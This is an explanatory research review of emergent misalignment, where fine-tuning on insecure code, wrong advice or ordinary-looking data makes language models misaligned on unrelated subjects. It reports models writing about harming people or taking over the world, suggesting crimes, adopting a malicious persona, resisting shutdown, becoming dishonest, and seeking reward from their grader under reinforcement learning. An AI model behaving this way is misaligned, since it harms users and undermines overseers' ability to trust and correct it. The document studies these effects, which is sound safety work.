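In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had security holes. When they asked the model about other subjects, it sometimes wrote about harming people or taking over the world. They called this effect emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers and users want. A control model fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code does not by itself explain the result.

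The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected afterwards for their interesting answers, but 6% on 48 questions that the same team had registered in advance. The 6% figure is the fairer estimate because those questions weren't selected for their answers.

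Other kinds of bad training data have the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Models trained on each of the wrong-answer datasets gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, while models trained on the matching right answers did not. When a user asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

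Similarity to the training data still matters to some extent. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports a similar experiment in which training OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on wrong advice about cars, careers or education raised the share of misaligned answers from under 5% to over 40%. Misaligned answers were most common on questions about safety and harm, which the researchers considered closest to the training data, and less common on questions about worldview or everyday relationships.

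Even harmless training data can change unrelated behaviour. Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to use archaic bird names, and it took on a nineteenth-century persona on subjects other than birds. They called such effects weird generalization. Some of these effects disappear when researchers repeat the training on the same data.

### One persona behind many answers

A model could fit the insecure code by learning a narrow rule, such as leaving security holes in Python programs, or by becoming more like a careless or malicious author in general. Pretraining included text by many kinds of authors, so the model may already have features for such authors. Strengthening one of these features would make insecure code more probable, along with everything else that kind of author might write.

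Bayes' rule gives a rough picture of why a broad change can be easier than a narrow one, since code can be evidence of its author's character. Suppose a model initially gives 1% weight to a malicious author, who writes insecure code 90% of the time, and 99% to a helpful author, who does so 5% of the time. Each insecure example multiplies the odds on the malicious author by 90/5, or 18. Two examples raise them from 1:99 to 324:99, a probability of 77%. Each secure example multiplies the odds by 10/95, so training on secure code lowers them. Gradient training doesn't follow Bayes' rule exactly and needs far more than two examples.

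Wang and colleagues looked for such a character inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, whose entries ideally each stand for one concept, and had trained it on a sample of the model's pretraining data. Their search had three steps:

1. Among 2.1 million entries, they picked the 1,000 that rose most on the test questions after training on wrong answers.
2. They added each of these artificially to the original model's features, and kept the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers.
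3. They read the pretraining texts on which each of the ten was most active.

The entry with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others were most active on sarcasm, including long passages of sarcastic bad advice. Adding the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. The rise in this feature's activation was also enough on its own to separate all the misaligned models in the study from all the aligned ones.

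Reinforcement learning produced the same effect. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a single number, so the model had no example answers from which to copy a malicious style. It still became misaligned, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy persona".

The effect was also easy to reverse. After training on insecure code, 35 more training steps on secure code, with four examples per step, cut the rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%. The same number of steps on correct health advice cut it to 0.5%. We would expect this if the original training had mainly strengthened one shared trait, because data from any subject could then weaken it. But the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code, so it had kept part of the narrow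 skill.

The word "persona" may oversimplify what changed. Adding the toxic persona feature led to more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors. Those came from other features, such as one for satire. Models trained on different datasets misbehaved in different ways, and no model's behaviour matched the effect of any single feature. The researchers chose the ten features for how strongly they caused misalignment, so that effect isn't independent evidence. The stronger evidence is that the leading feature turned out to be about characters, and that the same features worked across many fine-tuned models.

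An experiment on system prompts, the instructions that set up a conversation, also tests this account. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that fine-tuning under a system prompt carries over more broadly when the persona the prompt evokes is closer, in the model's internal features, to the model's default persona. The researchers then moved the two personas closer by training the model, on separate web text, to answer under the prompt as it would without one, and later fine-tuning under that prompt carried over more broadly. Because the researchers changed the distance themselves, this is better evidence than a correlation, though it concerns transfer between prompts more than transfer between subjects.

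### Is the cause too much training?

Schreiber and Goldstein think emergent misalignment results from training for too long. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion weights, on secure and insecure code, with two random seeds each. The models then completed 240 unfinished sentences, and another model scored the completions. One sentence began with the writer being betrayed by someone they trusted. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the writer end the friendship after training on secure code, but go after the person with a gun after training on insecure code.

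With both seeds, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became significantly more misaligned than their secure-code versions. Three other models did with one seed. Larger models tended to become more misaligned (correlation 0.67). Schreiber and Goldstein then found the last saved copy of each affected model that had no significant misalignment. The table shows which of the 40 training steps that copy came from and how much of the skill of writing insecure code the model had learned by then.

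| Model | Seed | Last step without significant misalignment | Skill learned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1 | 8 | 93.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2 | 8 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 2 | 36 | 98.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1 | 24 | 96.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2 | 12 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 2 | 32 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2 | 28 | 87.2 |

In five of the seven cases, a developer could have stopped training early, kept over 90% of the skill and avoided significant misalignment. OpenAI doesn't give customers copies of GPT-4o from the middle of training, so for that model Schreiber and Goldstein cut the learning rate to 3% of the default instead. This removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the skill.

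These results show that the narrow skill and the broad change can occur without each other. "Overtrained" is too strong a word, however, because all the runs made a single pass through 5,400 examples, and DeepSeek-V3.1 became misaligned after about a fifth of that pass. A model without statistically significant misalignment may still be slightly misaligned.

Early stopping failed when Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice. All 12 became misaligned, on average after learning only 39% of the task, and none could learn 90% of it without significant misalignment. They point out that medical advice is much closer than code to test questions about safety and harm. Part of the misalignment they measured in these models may be ordinary transfer between similar tasks.

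Two other studies also make it doubtful that better training settings are enough. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules on one narrow task. They did not find strong runs that fitted the task as well while leaving the model better aligned elsewhere. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion weights on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, then measured how often they gave unsafe advice on other subjects. For each pair of subjects, the results from all five models fell near one line:

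Φ⁻¹(rate on the other subject) ≈ a + b × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject).

Φ⁻¹ turns a rate into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. Training for longer, using a different learning rate or penalising large weights mostly moved a model along the line. These settings reduced the spillover mainly by making the model learn less of the task.

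The line might also explain why misalignment seems to appear late. With b = 0.8, near one of the slopes they measured, and an invented a of −2.5, a model that gives unsafe advice on the training subject 50% of the time gives it on the other subject 0.6% of the time. The rate on the other subject rises to 7% when the rate on the training subject is 90%, and to 26% when it is 99%. Most of the spillover therefore comes after the model has almost mastered the task, without any separate phase of overtraining. Mukherjee and colleagues used different data and measures from Schreiber and Goldstein, so this reconciliation of their results is a guess.

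### Spillover in a linear model

The persona account concerns language models and the characters they can imitate. In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues look for a cause that would apply to any network. Their argument is easiest to follow in a linear model, where the gradient of the output with respect to the weights is the input.

Suppose we fine-tune the model on one example, x, until its output there has changed by r. Gradient descent finds the smallest change in the weights that does this, which is r × x / ⟨x, x⟩. The brackets again stand for the weight-by-weight product. The output on any other input x′ then changes by

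r × ⟨x, x′⟩ / ⟨x, x⟩.

The change in the model's output on x′ is proportional to the overlap between the gradients at x and x′. For example, if x is (3, 4) and r is 5, the weights change by (0.6, 0.8), which also changes the output on other inputs.

| Other input | Distance from (3, 4) | Overlap with (3, 4) | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 1.4 | 24 | +4.8 |
| (4, −3) | 7.1 | 0 | 0 |
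| (−3, −4) | 10.0 | −25 | −5 |
| (40, 30) | 45.2 | 240 | +48 |

The output changes most for the input farthest from the training example, so distance between inputs is a poor guide to spillover. Awasthi and colleagues found the same in simulations where they spread the test inputs over increasingly wide regions. Larger inputs produce larger changes in a linear model anyway, which makes that result less surprising.

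### The general lower bound

For other networks, Awasthi and colleagues define spillover as half the average squared change in output over some chosen set of other inputs. They prove that

spillover ≥ c × (γ × ‖r‖ / σ)².

- ‖r‖ is the size of the change that fine-tuning has to make to the outputs on its own examples.
- σ is the most that a weight change of length 1 can alter those outputs.
- γ measures overlap. It is the least that a weight change of length 1 can alter the outputs on the other inputs, on average, if the change is a combination of the fine-tuning examples' gradients.
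- c is a constant that doesn't depend on the network. The formula also assumes that the outputs keep their original scale.

The proof has two main steps. First, changing the outputs on the training examples by ‖r‖ requires moving the weights by at least about ‖r‖/σ. Second, almost all of that movement is in directions made up of the training examples' gradients, and every unit of it changes the other outputs by at least γ. In the linear example with (4, 3) as the only other input, ‖r‖ is 5, σ is 5 and γ is 4.8. With c = ½, the bound is 11.52, which is half the square of 4.8.

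Keeping the weights close to their original values, as many fine-tuning methods do, doesn't solve this problem. By the formula, if every input in the example were ten times as large, the same edit would need only a tenth of the weight change, but each unit of change would have ten times the effect, so the output on the second input would still change by 4.8. Gradient descent has already found the smallest weight change that fits the example, so a penalty on weight change can reduce spillover only by preventing the model from fully learning the edit.

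Avoiding the spillover can require a larger change to the weights. To raise the output on (3, 4) by 5 without changing the output on (4, 3), the weights have to change by about (−2.1, 2.9), which is 3.6 times as long as the original change. The developer would also need to know in advance that the output on (4, 3) should stay the same.

Awasthi and colleagues tested a linear model, a two-layer network and a small network with one attention layer. They pretrained each on two groups of inputs, changed the labels of a few examples from one group, fine-tuned on those examples and measured the change on the other group. This spillover increased with the overlap between the groups. Penalising weight movement in the attention network made the weights move less, but large overlap still produced large spillover.

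This theorem's conditions differ from those of the insecure-code experiment. It assumes squared loss, while language models train on the probability of the next token, and it assumes that the weights move so little that the gradients barely change. The number of fine-tuning examples also has to be small, because γ is the weakest effect among all combinations of their gradients. If even one combination has no effect on the other inputs, γ is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing. Such a combination is much more likely with 6,000 programs than with a handful of examples. The bound also applies only to the size of the change, not its direction, so it can't explain why insecure code would make a model malicious rather than more polite.

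The theorem still fits well with the persona account. If a model uses one feature for a character's code, advice and opinions, the gradients for all three will overlap through the weights that control that feature. Zhang and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning of language models shifted the internal features for training questions and for unrelated test questions in overlapping directions. They measured features rather than gradients, so this supports the theorem only indirectly.

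The theorem also suggests that limiting which weights can change should matter more than limiting how far they change. Mukherjee and colleagues' results agree, though they did not set out to test it. For one Qwen model, the slope b varied by at most 0.13 across LoRA widths and weight penalties, but fell by a median of 0.28 when they trained only the last three layers instead of all of them. The model could therefore learn the unsafe advice with less effect on other subjects. Training only the first three layers often made the slope steeper. Flattery, however, spread to other subjects about as strongly as it appeared in the training subject, whichever layers they trained.

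### Harmless data

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's safety training. The effect differs between languages, so a developer who tests safety only in English can miss the damage. In experiments from June 2026, researchers translated harmless training data into nine languages and fine-tuned Llama-3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma-3 models on it. In some combinations of model, training language and test language, the models complied with four times as many harmful requests as before. Their scores on general ability did not reflect this. Training in languages other than English often changed the models' internal features less than training in English did, yet it could make a model comply with almost everything or refuse almost everything.

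A commercial model has had a similar problem. Anthropic found only after releasing Claude Opus 4.7 that a dataset for teaching business skills had made the model more dishonest, according to Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*.

Ye and colleagues then searched for more such datasets automatically. They looked for sets of about 150 ordinary-looking questions and answers that would give a small Qwen model one of eight unrelated behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or writing like someone from the nineteenth century. They found 6,575. One set contained everyday questions with nothing distressing in them, but the model fine-tuned on it answered criticism with repetitive apologies. The new behaviours often appeared at modest rates, and some did not return when the team trained on the same data again. Still, 72% of the datasets also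 had their effect on all five other models the team tried. The known examples are therefore probably not flukes, although a deliberate search gives little evidence of how often ordinary data have such effects.

### How traits spread in reinforcement learning

A trait can spread in RL only if some of the model's answers already show it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows an idea from population genetics to predict how fast that happens. In each batch, the log-weight of a behaviour, which determines how probable it is, rises in proportion to

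share of answers that show the behaviour × average advantage of those answers,

where the advantage is how far an answer's reward lies above that of the model's other answers to the same problem. The report's authors could predict the growth of behaviours during RL better from these two quantities than from how common the behaviours were at the start.

The formula helps explain why varied training can favour general strategies. Suppose a trick works in only one environment, where 20% of answers use it, while a general strategy works everywhere but appears in 5% of answers. Suppose also that both give the same advantage when used. If training uses that environment alone, the trick grows four times as fast as the general strategy. If training uses ten equally common environments, the trick appears in only 2% of all answers, and the general strategy grows two and a half times as fast as the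 trick.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) sets out a fuller theory. Its method, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The method predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model tries to work out what its grader will reward instead of just doing the task. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a separate toy model, in which enough training variety lets reward-seeking become dominant even if it is very rare at the start.

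Evidence from full-sized models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that later versions of OpenAI's o3 from one RL run sided more with what they believed their grader wanted. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate this with Olmo 3 and found no such effect. This shows that RL doesn't always produce reward-seeking, but it doesn't show that the original result was wrong, because the two models were trained differently.

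Good traits can spread the same way. OpenAI reported that RL on scenarios rewarding truthfulness and other desirable traits improved behaviour on several broader tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, replicated the main results on one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, but got much weaker results on others. They suspect that their training data were not good enough for newer models, which also had less room to improve.

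### Can anyone measure the closeness beforehand?

Learning two tasks can require similar changes to the network even when their content is unrelated. Insecure code and advice about money have no subject in common, but both depend on what sort of character the model is imitating. If tasks count as similar when they require similar changes, these cases still fit the rule that fine-tuning transfers between similar tasks. However, this explanation is circular unless someone can measure that similarity independently of whether transfer occurs.

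Some quantities that might predict spillover can be measured before fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues used only the original model's internal features on the test questions to partly predict which answers would become misaligned. The distance between personas in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* can also be measured before the final stage of training. Awasthi and colleagues' overlap depends only on the original weights and the two sets of inputs, so a developer could in principle estimate it for a language model, but they have not yet shown that it predicts spillover in language models.

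Other methods need some training first. Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tune several models to fit the line for a pair of subjects, then use it to predict a new model's rate on the other subject from its rate on the training subject. For models left out of the fit, the predictions typically explained 67% of the variation in unsafe advice and 94% of the variation in flattery. The toxic persona feature can give an early warning after a training run. Wang and colleagues found that it rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, while their behavioural tests showed no misalignment until the share of bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

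Reading the data takes fewer resources than the other ways of predicting these changes. Ye and colleagues asked 21 machine-learning researchers to guess which of the eight behaviours each of several datasets would produce. Many datasets produced more than one, so a random guess would have been right half the time. The researchers were right 63% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86% of the time. Part of the model's lead came from often answering "resisting shutdown", which about two thirds of the datasets produced. Always giving that answer would have beaten the researchers' score. When Ye and colleagues counted only the behaviour each dataset was designed to produce as correct, the researchers scored 21% and the model 57%, against 12.5% for random guessing.

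All these methods require someone to choose the behaviour or the test questions in advance. The guessers picked from a list of eight behaviours, and the overlap in the theorem is always with a particular set of other inputs. A developer who fine-tunes a model on bird names can measure how close that task is to questions about the current year only if they think to test those questions.
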